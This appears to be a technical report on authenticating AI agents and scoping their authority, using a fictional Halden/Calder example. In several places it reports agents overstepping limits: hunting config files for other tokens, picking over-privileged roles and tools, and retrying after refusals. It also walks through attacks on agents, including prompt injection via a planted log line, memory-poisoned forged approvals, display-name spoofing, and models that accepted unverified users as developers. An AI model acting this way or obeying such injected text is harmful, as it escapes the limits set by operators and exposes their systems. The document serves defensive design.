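An agent that can't verify a stated identity might test it by asking questions. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chat models that they were talking to one of their own developers. All five replied that they couldn't verify this. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that only a real developer could answer, and prepared answers from public information and general engineering knowledge.

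Claude refused to write such a test. ChatGPT wrote one but concluded that the answers showed what the user knew, not who the user was. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

When an enrolled agent reconnects, the host checks its signature against the key it recorded at enrolment. These models had no correct answers on file to compare with, so they made up the questions and judged the replies by their own idea of a good answer. Harder questions wouldn't help, because nothing ties an answer to a particular person.

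Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model, which is too few to compare the models with confidence. They found no sign that the verdict changed anyone's access, but for Qwen and Mistral this finding relies on the models' own replies. They describe a danger if software later copies "verified developer" from the conversation into an agent's memory and another component treats it as fact.

### Checking the sender before the model reads the message

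Halden can instead have ordinary code identify the sender:

1. The chat service delivers each message with the sender's permanent account ID, over a connection or with a signature that Halden's software can verify.
2. The messaging layer, the program that receives messages before the model does, looks up the ID in a list the agent can't edit. It drops messages from anyone who isn't on it.
3. It attaches a label to the request in a separate field that no message text can change. Abbas and Xu propose that the label contain the role, who issued it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires.
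4. The model reads the message and proposes an action.
5. Code outside the model compares the action with what that sender may request, using the rule E = U ∩ C ∩ P with U taken from the label.

OpenClaw's security guidance similarly recommends deciding first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act, while assuming that the model can be manipulated. By default, a stranger who sends a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until somebody approves the sender. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, checks the sender's Discord account against a list of allowed users before it loads the conversation.

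A list of allowed senders wouldn't have been enough for Ash, because the researchers wanted many people to be able to talk to it. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent can steer the same tools. Ash also needed step 5, so that an account listed under its own ID could ask questions but not order a shutdown.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports an experiment on step 5. One agent approved tasks and another carried them out. The attack poisoned the first agent's memory so that it forged approvals. Without outside checks, the forged approval led to action in every trial. When code checked a token and a policy before any action was taken, there were no unauthorised actions, although the first agent remained compromised. The experiment ran 180 trials in each condition, all on one codebase.

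Outside checks act only after an approval, so they can't recover legitimate tasks that a confused model blocks. In another attack from the same experiment, the approving agent blocked 49.1 percent of legitimate tasks as suspicious with the checks on and 59.3 percent without them. The checks can't explain that difference, since they have no effect on tasks the agent blocks.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) goes further and argues that attack success depends only on how the agents are connected, not on which model they use. The paper did find little variation across three models. But its formula for success leaves out the model from the start, so it can't prove that the model is irrelevant, and role spoofing rates vary considerably between models. The formula is still a fair description of a missing check, since any model can be fooled sometimes.

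### Why the label should go to code

If Halden shows the verified label to the model and lets it decide, harm could increase. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested three agent programs, and harm rose in all of them when agents were given proof that the identities they saw were genuine. The researchers attribute the rise to the proof making the identity more persuasive. Hiding identities worked better, improving 20 of 24 measurements. All of these tests used one model, MiniMax-M3.

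*ClawSafety* (2026) found a similar effect with unverified names. In eight test cases, agents leaked all 40 planted secrets when the malicious email appeared to come from a named colleague. They leaked 19 when the researchers replaced colleagues' names with job titles. The agents seemed to treat a familiar name as a reason to follow the message's instructions.

A sender with a genuine identity can also misstate what somebody agreed to. In an example from *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), an agreement to prepare a draft does not permit publishing it, so the agent needs an authorisation record as well as the sender's name.

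Shared conversations make step 5 harder. Suppose Petrie, who may only read, writes something in a channel, and Amsel then asks the agent to "do what's needed". Amsel's label permits administrative actions, but Petrie's text may determine which one the agent chooses. Halden could limit each action to the rights shared by everyone whose text the model has read, which here would allow only reading. This is safe but restrictive, because a single web page by an unknown author would leave the agent with no rights. Keeping a separate conversation for each person, as Hermes does by default, prevents colleagues' messages from influencing each other's requests, but text from web pages can still do so.

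| What the attacker does | Model judges by name | Model compares IDs | Code checks ID and rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the owner's display name | May succeed | Fails if the model makes the comparison | Fails |
| Has the agent rewrite the owner's ID in its own files | Not needed | May succeed | Fails if the agent can't edit the list |
| Plants text in a page the agent reads for its owner | May succeed | May succeed | May succeed, within the owner's rights |
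| Uses the owner's real account | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

### Code that checks the wrong field

A check in code can fail if it relies on information that an impostor can change. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 OpenClaw advisories and found 13 in which lists of allowed senders relied on names that users could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat platform, OpenClaw accepted either the permanent account ID or the display name, so anyone could get in by changing their display name to match an allowed user's. On Telegram it accepted usernames, which a stranger can claim after the owner gives them up.

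The developers had a test that checked that matching by name worked. After the Telegram fix, they reversed the test so that it passed only if the program blocked the message. Ten more advisories describe programs that accepted requests without verifying that the chat platform had sent them. An attacker could presumably have sent a message with Amsel's real ID to one of these programs.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to developers writing a separate check for each platform, and argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. Later advisories support them. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) describes name matching on Discord, fixed in version 2026.5.7, and OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) describes it on Slack. Both have a severity of 8.6. An earlier advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-f6h3-846h-2r8w* (2026), reports that the list of people allowed to use elevated tools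 also accepted more kinds of identity than its developers intended.

The label that identifies a caller as the owner also needs protection. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44118*, before version 2026.4.22 a program on the same machine could make itself the owner by changing a field in its request. The code enforced the owner's rights properly but let the caller set that label.

According to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, matching by name is now off by default, and the setting that restores it has "dangerously" in its name. OpenClaw also stops agents from changing Discord roles or banning members unless an administrator enables those actions.

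### What verified labels cost

Someone has to collect the permanent IDs and keep them up to date. When OpenClaw stopped accepting Telegram usernames, existing lists of usernames would have stopped working, so the developers added a tool that looked up each username and replaced it with the ID. If a username had already passed to someone else, the tool would presumably have recorded the new holder's ID, so an administrator should check the results.

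Strict checks also shut out authorized people. If Amsel writes from a new account, the messaging layer treats her as a stranger. OpenClaw's pairing codes expire after an hour, and by default OpenClaw holds at most three pending requests per channel, so a few strangers could keep a new employee waiting. Halden can define its list as everyone who can see a certain Discord channel, but if the Discord lookup fails, OpenClaw refuses the sender. Refusing is the right choice for administrative requests, though it could lock staff out during an outage.

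Agents that work across several platforms need a verified link between each person's accounts. If Halden links Amsel's Discord account to her email address, anyone who gets into either account may gain the rights of both.

### When the owner's account is stolen

A thief who takes over Amsel's account writes under her real ID, so every check passes even though she isn't the one writing.

Shapira and colleagues tested Doug and Mira, two Claude agents owned by Andy. A researcher emailed the agents from the researcher's own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe this and asked for confirmation on Discord. Andy's account replied that he was still their creator, and they took this as proof, although someone who had stolen the account would have given the same reply. Each agent also treated the other's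 agreement as support, even though both relied on the same Discord account.

When the researcher offered a photograph or answers to personal questions, Doug refused because the sender would be choosing what counted as proof. Doug's position is sounder than Qwen's or Mistral's, but it gives an owner who really has lost the account no way to recover it.

*Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a test of social engineering against seven models, suggests that attackers do better when they control the people an agent might consult. The average attack success rate rose from 19.9 percent at the third of four difficulty levels to 27.4 percent at the fourth, which adds accomplices. For Kimi K3, it rose from 15.1 to 32.9 percent. The levels also differ in other ways, so accomplices may not explain the whole increase.

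Halden therefore needs to set up a second way to reach Amsel, one that doesn't depend on the chat service, before anything goes wrong. She could register a hardware key and sign administrative requests with it, so that a thief with only her chat account could do no more than read and write. In case she loses the key or her account, she could record her telephone number and name a colleague who can confirm the loss in person.

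Halden can accept weaker evidence for suspending her administrative rights than for giving them to a new account. If Petrie reports that her account is behaving oddly, suspending it for an hour does much less harm than leaving a thief in control. Anyone able to trigger a suspension could also lock her out, so only listed staff should be able to trigger one, and another administrator should be able to lift it. The agent's own suspicion can also count as a report, provided that code lets the model refuse or pause a request but never grant a sender more than the label allows.

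## Granting administrative access for one task

Even if Halden identifies everyone who sends requests to Calder's agent, anyone who misleads the agent or steals its token can use whatever access it holds at that moment. To limit how long administrative access lasts, Halden can start the agent with read access, grant administrative access for one named action, and revoke that access when the agent finishes the action or after a few minutes.

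Security engineers call this just-in-time access. Its aim is zero standing privilege, meaning no account holds administrative rights permanently. Companies first used just-in-time access for human administrators, who open a time-limited session with a login or an approved ticket. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a stricter version for agents, in which each credential covers one signed description of an action and works only once.

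The agent still needs one credential to request another. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the login identity separate from the authority to act. Calder's agent would log in with its own key, which opens only the update log. When it asks to remove a named account, the host checks the user, the policy and the particular call before issuing another credential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to attach permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity.

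Companies assign permissions to human employees by role because nobody could work out new ones before every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. However capable an agent is, it can't misuse a credential it never received, unless it can find the same credential somewhere else.

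### Exposure in hours

Suppose Calder's agent does one half-hour maintenance job a week and needs administrative access for one action in each.

| Arrangement | Hours of administrative access a year |
| --- | --- |
| Standing administrator role | 8,760 |
| Access raised for the whole job | 26 |
| Five-minute token for the one action | 4.3 |

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports production deployments that kept tokens with four-month lifetimes in vaults for agents to use. A thief who copied one on its first day would have about four months to use it. The foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes.

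These hours are a fair measure of the risk from a thief who strikes at a random time, but a poor measure of the risk from the planted line, because the agent reads the update log during the job. If Halden raises access for the whole job, the agent is an administrator when it reads the line, so cutting the hours from 8,760 to 26 doesn't hinder the attack. The five-minute token helps if the agent reads the log first and the token then covers only the action the agent named.

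The agent's changes to the host also remain after its token expires. An administrator account it created will still exist, and a command line it opened may stay open unless the host closes it.

### A price on extra access

Agents often take more access than they need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases. They propose a small baseline of access and an outer limit set by the agent's owner. Between the two, the agent can get temporary access by drawing on a budget that refills over time. While planning, it can see how much of the budget each kind of access would use, so it can choose a route that uses less or give back access it no longer needs.

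The price depends on how powerful the access is, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here s multiplies the price, and φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send data out. With one of these present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The host refuses to add the third, regardless of price.

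At Halden, this would block the account clean-up if the agent had first read the update log (untrusted text) and the staff directory (sensitive data). Giving up its read access wouldn't help, because the log's text would still be in the model's context. Amsel would have to start a new session and give the agent only the name of the account, which would also keep the planted line out of the job that needs administrative rights. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested how well the scheme works, or whether a language model would take the prices into account.

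### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, describes in detail how a host could grant access one action at a time. The design has not been fully implemented, and Ganesan has not measured its speed or usability. His security analysis is informal, but he plans to check the protocol with a formal verifier.

The design treats the agent, meaning the model's process and everything it starts, as untrusted. A separate program, the runtime, launches the agent and owns its network connections. A third program, the authenticator, runs with its own privileges. It keeps the keys in secure hardware, checks requests and signs them. In the example, all three run on Calder's computers, and the Halden server is the host.

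Ganesan keeps the keys outside the model's process because safeguards inside that process fail when the model does. In one group of attacks he lists, files in a code repository bypassed the agents' own trust prompts. With the authenticator, a hijacked model can request an action but has no key to copy. The authenticator also makes a separate key for each host, so the key for the Halden server doesn't work anywhere else.

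The runtime, never the model, supplies the host's address. Suppose the planted line tells the agent to log in at a site that an attacker controls, and that site passes on a challenge from the real Halden server. If the model supplied the address, it could give Halden's, and the attacker could forward the signed reply to Halden and get in. The runtime reads the attacker's address from the live connection and has no key for it. Web browsers protect passkeys the same way.

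Hosts also need a measure of how well the agent's key is protected. The authenticator reduces the hardware's attestation evidence to one of four assurance levels, so Halden doesn't have to interpret every manufacturer's format.

| Level | Where the key is |
| --- | --- |
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud platform's identity |
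| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, with the agent's software outside it |
| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates and measures the agent's software |

Halden could accept AL1 for reading logs and require AL2 for any change. The levels describe only how well the key is protected.

### The mandate

A mandate is a statement, signed by a person, that limits what the agent's credential may do. Amsel's might contain these terms:

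| Field | Amsel's mandate |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's key | The fingerprint of the key Calder's agent uses for Halden |
| Authenticator | Calder's, at AL2 or higher |
| Hosts | `tools.halden.example` |
| Permitted actions | Read the update log, restart the delivery database, remove one named account |
| Actions that need fresh approval | The restart and the removal |
| Passing the task to another agent | Not allowed |
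| Expiry | 23:00 tonight |

Amsel reads a plain-language version of the mandate on her phone and signs the mandate with her passkey. A passkey normally signs a challenge from a website. Here the challenge is a hash of the mandate, so existing passkeys work unmodified. Any later change to the mandate changes the hash and invalidates her signature.

If Amsel allowed the agent to pass the task to a second agent, the second agent's mandate could only narrow hers. It couldn't add a host or an action, extend the expiry or lower the assurance level.

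*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes a way to tie the person to the permission with a face scan. The method combines the scan with the agent's identifier and scope, so that a service can recover the identifier and scope only with a stored template of the same face. On the test images, it accepted 96 percent of genuine matches and no false ones. The host would learn who delegated the task, but a face scan is no better than a passkey at showing that the person read the terms.

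### A restart, from request to expiry

While reading the update log, Calder's agent finds that a security update won't take effect until the delivery database restarts.

1. The agent asks to restart the database, and the Halden server sends a fresh challenge.
2. The runtime adds the server's address from the live connection.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. The host and the action are on the list, the mandate hasn't expired, and the key is still at AL2. The restart needs fresh approval.
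4. The authenticator sends Amsel's phone a summary of this one action.
5. Amsel approves, and her passkey signs a hash of the request, including the challenge. Nobody can reuse that signature for a second restart.
6. The authenticator signs the request and sends it to the Halden server with Amsel's approval attached.
7. The server makes nine checks, in the order below, and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.
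8. The agent restarts the database, and the token expires.

| Host's check | What it keeps out |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it | Unknown and withdrawn keys |
| 2. The address in the request is the host's own | Signatures made for another site |
| 3. The challenge is fresh and unused | Replayed requests |
| 4. The signature is valid | Parties without the key |
| 5. The request counter has gone up | Some uses of a copied key |
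| 6. The mandate is the registered one and hasn't expired | Altered or old mandates |
| 7. The mandate permits the action | Actions Amsel didn't list |
| 8. The assurance level satisfies the mandate and the host's policy | Keys with weak protection |
| 9. A valid approval covers this request, if the action needs one | Actions Amsel hasn't approved |

The first five checks identify the credential used for the request, and the other four determine what it permits. Halden could have its login service do the policy checks, but Ganesan requires the server to do the cryptographic checks itself. The token should cover only this restart, because with general write access the agent could do other things until the token expired.

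Amsel's mandate must not also let the agent edit the database's start-up script, because the restart would run whatever the agent had put there.

### A new administrator account

Next, the agent reads the planted line and asks the Halden server to create an administrator. The authenticator doesn't find that action in the mandate, so it refuses to sign and records the refusal. Amsel gets no prompt, so she can't approve the account by mistake.

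If an intruder replaced Calder's authenticator with one that signs anything, the Halden server's seventh check would still fail, because the server registered the mandate when it enrolled the key. The intruder could send Amsel a draft of a wider mandate, but the mandate would need her passkey signature. Halden should review new mandates separately from routine approvals, since Amsel might otherwise sign one as quickly as she approves a restart.

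Microsoft already enforces a fixed prohibition of this kind in Entra. Administrators can't assign an agent's identity the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role, or grant it permissions such as full control of all user accounts. According to the documentation, agents can have only lower-privileged roles, but the list of allowed roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, whose holders manage a company's email and shared files. The ban can also block legitimate work, so Amsel would probably have to remove the former employee's account from an Entra directory herself.

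### How carefully people approve

The restart depended on Amsel reading the summary on her phone. Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST, compare agents that ask too often to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Frequent requests from agents can lead users to approve them by reflex even when there is no attacker. Some agents can also ask users for extra information during a task, and Fisher and Galluzzo warn that they might ask for a password.

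Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 percent. These rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of requests if one in 200 were dangerous.

The newer article reports a more direct measure of care. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. They caught about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than Amsel would on her own server, so she might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in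 the result, which favoured its automated reviewer. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with NIST's warning.

Approvers may also get too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains. The Agent Authenticator has the same weakness if the mandate permits the agent to run scripts, because a summary can describe the command exactly without helping Amsel judge the request. Ganesan says only user studies can show whether people would read the summaries.

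### Fewer prompts, better prompts or a second approver

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of doing this on 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject each action. Another had an automated reviewer that passed the harmless actions and referred the rest to them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

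The standing rules cut the prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group with rules stopped 39.6 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6 percent for people who were asked to approve every action. The group with rules set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it saw. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

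Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment, and nobody's real accounts were at risk. The study still suggests that Halden gains more from outright prohibitions than from fewer questions.

Users may pay more attention to a plan they approve in advance than to individual prompts. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they notice dangerous ones, because a user may reject a plan for being a poor solution. Fisher and Galluzzo mention such "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. A plan limits the agent only if code enforces it, as the host enforces a mandate. Amsel could read one mandate in the afternoon instead of answering a series of prompts at night.

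Even with a second approver, many dangerous requests could get through. If Amsel and Petrie were each as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and decided independently, both would miss a dangerous request 75 percent of the time. Petrie might also approve because Amsel already had, which would make misses more likely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published with Australia's partners in May, recommends requiring human approval as well as agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. It also advises that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that requests to delete logs wait for a person. Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested two approvers. Requiring a second approver is reasonable for a rare act that nobody can undo, such as deleting the delivery records, but too burdensome for every restart.

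Halden could also have software review each request. In Anthropic's experiment, the software blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have raised this only to 89.6 percent. But an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice fits its data if such reviews are rare and the reviewer hasn't already answered dozens of prompts that day.

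For Halden, I would combine these in a fixed order. The mandate rules out most actions, software reviews the rest, and Amsel approves the few that would be hard to reverse.

An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another approach. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach stayed within the intended limit. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Halden could similarly suspend the mandate after a few refusals.

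### Identity is not authority

In *Identity Is Not Authority*, a response to NIST's post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies objected that identifying and authenticating an agent doesn't establish its authority to take a particular consequential action.

The objection is right about authentication, and mandates answer part of it, but an agent can still do the wrong thing within its mandate. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a refund within the agent's authorised limit, which ordinary access control accepts even if the case needed a manager. In an example from the Australian guidance, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

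| What Calder's agent does | What can stop it |
| --- | --- |
| Creates an administrator | The mandate, which doesn't list the action |
| Restarts the wrong service | The mandate, if it names the service |
| Restarts the right service while drivers are loading | The host's policy, if it has a rule about times |
| Removes the listed account a day after Halden rehired its owner | Only somebody who knows about the rehiring |

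Code can check the first three actions because someone can state the rule in advance. The last action follows every rule but is still a mistake. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can verify whether an action follows the rules but can only estimate whether the user wanted it. Its stronger argument is that nobody can observe what the user had in mind, so even afterwards the host has nothing to compare the action with. It also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide such questions for every possible program. That argument is weaker because a host has to judge one proposed action, not every program.

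The paper recommends that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, uncertain score for intent. It criticises the name of "Verifiable Intent", a standard from Mastercard and Google, for suggesting that a system can verify intent. Halden's log could likewise record that a removal was within the mandate without implying that Amsel wanted it.

Halden can limit this kind of mistake without guessing anyone's intentions by making "remove" disable an account for 30 days before deleting it. Amsel could then restore the rehired employee's access in a minute. The Australian guidance also advises organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency for now.

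### Agents that run under a user's own account

Temporary access works only if the agent has to ask for it. Suppose Amsel runs a coding agent on her laptop under her own account, and her browser is logged in to the Halden server as an administrator. The agent may be able to use that browser session or read a token from her files. The server would then receive the agent's request as Amsel's own, with no mandate attached, and would not run the nine checks.

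This can happen without an attacker. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic's reviewer caught the mismatch, but a host that received the same command through a user's own login would treat it as a legitimate command from an administrator.

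The Agent Authenticator is also weaker on personal computers, where it often can't verify which program requested a signature. It doesn't control local actions that need no credential, such as editing a file. The agent's own runtime reports those, so the record is only as reliable as the runtime.

Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. The OpenID group recommends that local agents get short-lived tokens in their own name instead of reusing the user's session. Amsel could give the agent a separate operating-system account that can't read her files or browser data. This makes the agent less useful, because many people install one to work with their files.

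She could also give up her own standing administrator role and raise her access with a hardware key that requires a touch each time. The agent can't touch the key, but it could start a login when she expects a prompt. A touch shows only that somebody was there, so the key or a second device needs to display the action she is approving.

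## When a system returns with a new identity

Calder's maintenance agent connects to Halden's server every week, and eventually something about it will change. One week, a client connects with a key that Halden's server has never recorded or approved. The client gives the agent's name, says that Calder has replaced the agent's server, and asks for the access it had last week. Someone has to decide whether this is the same agent or an impostor.

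*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) treats an AI agent's identity record, memory and versioned code as the parts that last, and the model, the machine and the chat accounts as replaceable. A name or ID number isn't enough to show that an agent is the same one over time, because anyone who copies its files to a second server copies the ID too. The agent also needs a traceable history and a record of who had the authority to change it.

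This definition suits an agent's owner better than it suits a host. If Calder replaces the model, its staff can reasonably keep treating the agent as the same one. But Amsel approved a program that she expected to behave in a certain way, and a new model may behave differently. In Zhao and Zhao's tests, an agent kept its identity, memory, code version and task numbers when they moved it from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, but they don't claim that it behaved the same afterwards. Halden can therefore accept that an agent has the same history and still reconsider what it may do.

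### Six kinds of change

| What changed | What Halden sees | Evidence of continuity | What can carry over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calder rotated the key | An unknown key | The old key's signature on the new one | Read and write |
| Calder lost the key | An unknown key | Calder's confirmation through a contact already on file | Nothing without a new approval |
| The agent moved to a new machine | An unknown key, or the old key if Calder copied it | The old key's signature and fresh attestation of the new machine | Read and write |
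| Calder upgraded the model | The same key | A new measurement, or notice from Calder | Read, and write after a review |
| Someone copied the instance | The same key, used by two programs | None, since both copies can sign | Nothing until Calder explains the copy |
| Another company took over the agent | Perhaps the same key | Statements from both companies | Nothing without a new approval |

Administrative access doesn't carry over in any row. OpenClaw's `operator.pairing` scope counts as administrative here because its holder manages other parties' access.

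A rotated key is the easiest case to prove. The agent writes a message m that names the old key, the new key, Halden's address and a fresh nonce, and signs it with both keys:

link ⇔ Verify(pk₁, m, σ₁) = 1 and Verify(pk₂, m, σ₂) = 1 and n = n₀ and pk₁ ∈ A

The old public key is pk₁, the new one is pk₂, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two signatures, and A is the set of approved keys. As before, n is the nonce in the message and n₀ is the one the server sent. The old key's signature shows that its holder chose the new key. The new key's signature stops that holder from naming somebody else's key, which would make the other party's actions appear under Calder's name in Halden's log.

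This proof is worthless if Calder is rotating the key because it fears a theft. A thief with a copy of the old key can use it to sign a new key of their own, and the server would then retire the key that the real agent still uses. Halden should keep retired keys on record so that the real agent's next login sets off an alarm. If Calder reports a suspected theft, Halden should ignore anything signed with the old key and treat the new key as a first enrolment.

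A system that has lost its key cannot sign with it, so Calder can only confirm the loss by telephone or in person, through a contact that Halden recorded earlier. Calling a number supplied with the request would reach whoever sent the request, who may be an impostor.

An agent's operator can change while its key stays the same. Suppose Calder sells its maintenance business, including the servers and the agent, to a company called Orrin Systems. Every signature still verifies, but Halden has no contract with Orrin and never agreed to give Orrin's staff access to the delivery records. Zhao and Zhao class a copy under independent control as a new agent with a new identity. The same reasoning applies to a sale, because Halden approved the agent partly based on who would answer for it.

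Some identity systems keep the same identifier when keys change. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived AI identities, distinguishes changing a credential from replacing an identity, and notes that decentralised identifiers already let an owner change keys under a stable name. In OpenClaw, by contrast, a new key always creates a new device. A stable name lets Halden keep one log for the agent, but if the permissions belong to the name, anyone who adds a key to it inherits them all. Halden can avoid this by granting permissions to individual keys while keeping the agent's history under its name.

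### The default

If an agent claims to be a returning system but can't prove it, the host treats it as a first enrolment and denies access until somebody approves its key. The host ignores any history the agent describes, since an impostor could describe the same history.

The default depends on how much time each of the two possible mistakes would waste. Suppose that approving the key again takes Amsel ten minutes, and that cleaning up after an impostor with administrative access would take 200 hours. Requiring a new approval then saves time on average if more than one unproved claim in 1,200 is false. Cleaning up after an impostor with read access might take two hours, which moves the break-even point to one in 12. These figures are only illustrative, but the gap between them explains why read access can follow a proved link automatically and administrative access shouldn't.

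With a proved link, the most that can carry over is:

K = (G₁ ∖ {admin}) ∩ S ∩ P

G₁ is the set of scopes the old key held. As before, S is the set of scopes the agent requests, and P is the set Halden's policy allows. The symbol ∖ removes the administrative scopes from the set. Including P matters because Halden may have tightened its policy since it approved the old key.

### A decision procedure

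1. The host looks up the key. If Halden has retired or revoked it, the host refuses the login and alerts an administrator. If the key is on the approved list, the host goes to step 4.
2. For an unknown key, the host asks for a message signed by both an enrolled key and the new one. If the agent can't supply a valid one, the host treats the connection as a first enrolment and stops here.
3. If the message is valid, the host links the new key to the old record, retires the old key, cancels its tokens and closes its connections.
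4. The host compares the operator, machine, software and model with its record. A new operator means a first enrolment. If the machine, software or model doesn't match a value that an approver has accepted, the host suspends write access until somebody reviews the change.
5. The host grants no more than K.
6. If the agent needs administrative access, a person approves it again for one named task, for example through a mandate.

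Suppose Calder moves its agent to a new rented server. The old key can't leave the old server's TPM, so the agent's software generates a new key on the new machine. Before Calder switches off the old server, the agent signs the linking message with both keys. Halden verifies the signatures and retires the old key. The new server's processor is on the list Calder sent in advance and Amsel accepted, so it passes step 4, and the agent keeps its read and write access. The mandate for removing accounts doesn't cover the new key because it names the old key's fingerprint, so Amsel has to sign a new mandate.

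Zhao and Zhao's protocol stops the old instance before copying the agent's state, and activates the new one only after checking the copy. Otherwise both could act for Halden at once and might, for example, restart the same database twice. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that the protocol works only if the copies cooperate. If somebody keeps a working copy of the old credentials, only the service that accepts those credentials can block their use.

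If the old server had failed before it could sign, the procedure would end at step 2. Amsel would telephone Calder, compare fingerprints and approve the new key as if she had never dealt with the agent.

OpenClaw's *Migration guide* describes a simpler move. The user stops the gateway, copies its whole state directory to the new machine, including API keys and login tokens, and finds the messaging channels still connected with "no re-pairing needed". This is convenient, but the services at the other end see the same credentials as before and cannot detect a copy left on the old machine's unerased disk. Ganesan's authenticator design takes the opposite approach. A session that moves from a laptop to the cloud gets a new credential under a narrower mandate instead of a copy of the laptop's key.

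Suppose Calder keeps the server and upgrades the language model. The key is the same, so the agent passes step 1 and goes to step 4. If the attested program contains the digest of the model's weights, the upgrade changes the measurement. The server finds a value that nobody has accepted and suspends write access, but the agent can still read the update log. Amsel asks Calder what changed and whether it tested the new model against planted instructions. She then accepts the new value, and write access resumes.

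Without attestation, the login would not reveal the upgrade. Halden would depend on Calder to report it, and Calder might not know about it if a model provider made the change. Ramil and colleagues prove that their proposed behaviour check misses a substitution whenever every monitored measure, such as response time or refusal rate, stays within its tolerance. The check would therefore pass a new model that responded as quickly and refused as often as the old one but more readily obeyed an instruction planted in a log.

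### An empty list that restored old access

OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.25 had a flaw in the step that lets a known device enrol again. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53852 Detail* (2026), an authenticated operator could skip the check on what the caller may grant by submitting a re-pairing request with an empty scope list, and so restore broader scopes than intended. According to Corgea's copy of the developers' advisory, the flaw could also let scopes "broader than the caller should grant" be retained.

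Suppose Halden ran an affected gateway, and Amsel's old laptop was on record with `operator.admin`. Petrie holds only the read and pairing scopes. As in the approval rule, the requested scopes S have to fall within H, the scopes the caller holds:

| Petrie's request for the laptop | Is S within H? | Correct outcome | Outcome if empty means "as before" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S = {admin} | No | Refused | Refused |
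| S = {read} | Yes | {read} | {read} |
| S = { } | Yes, for any H | No scopes | {admin} |

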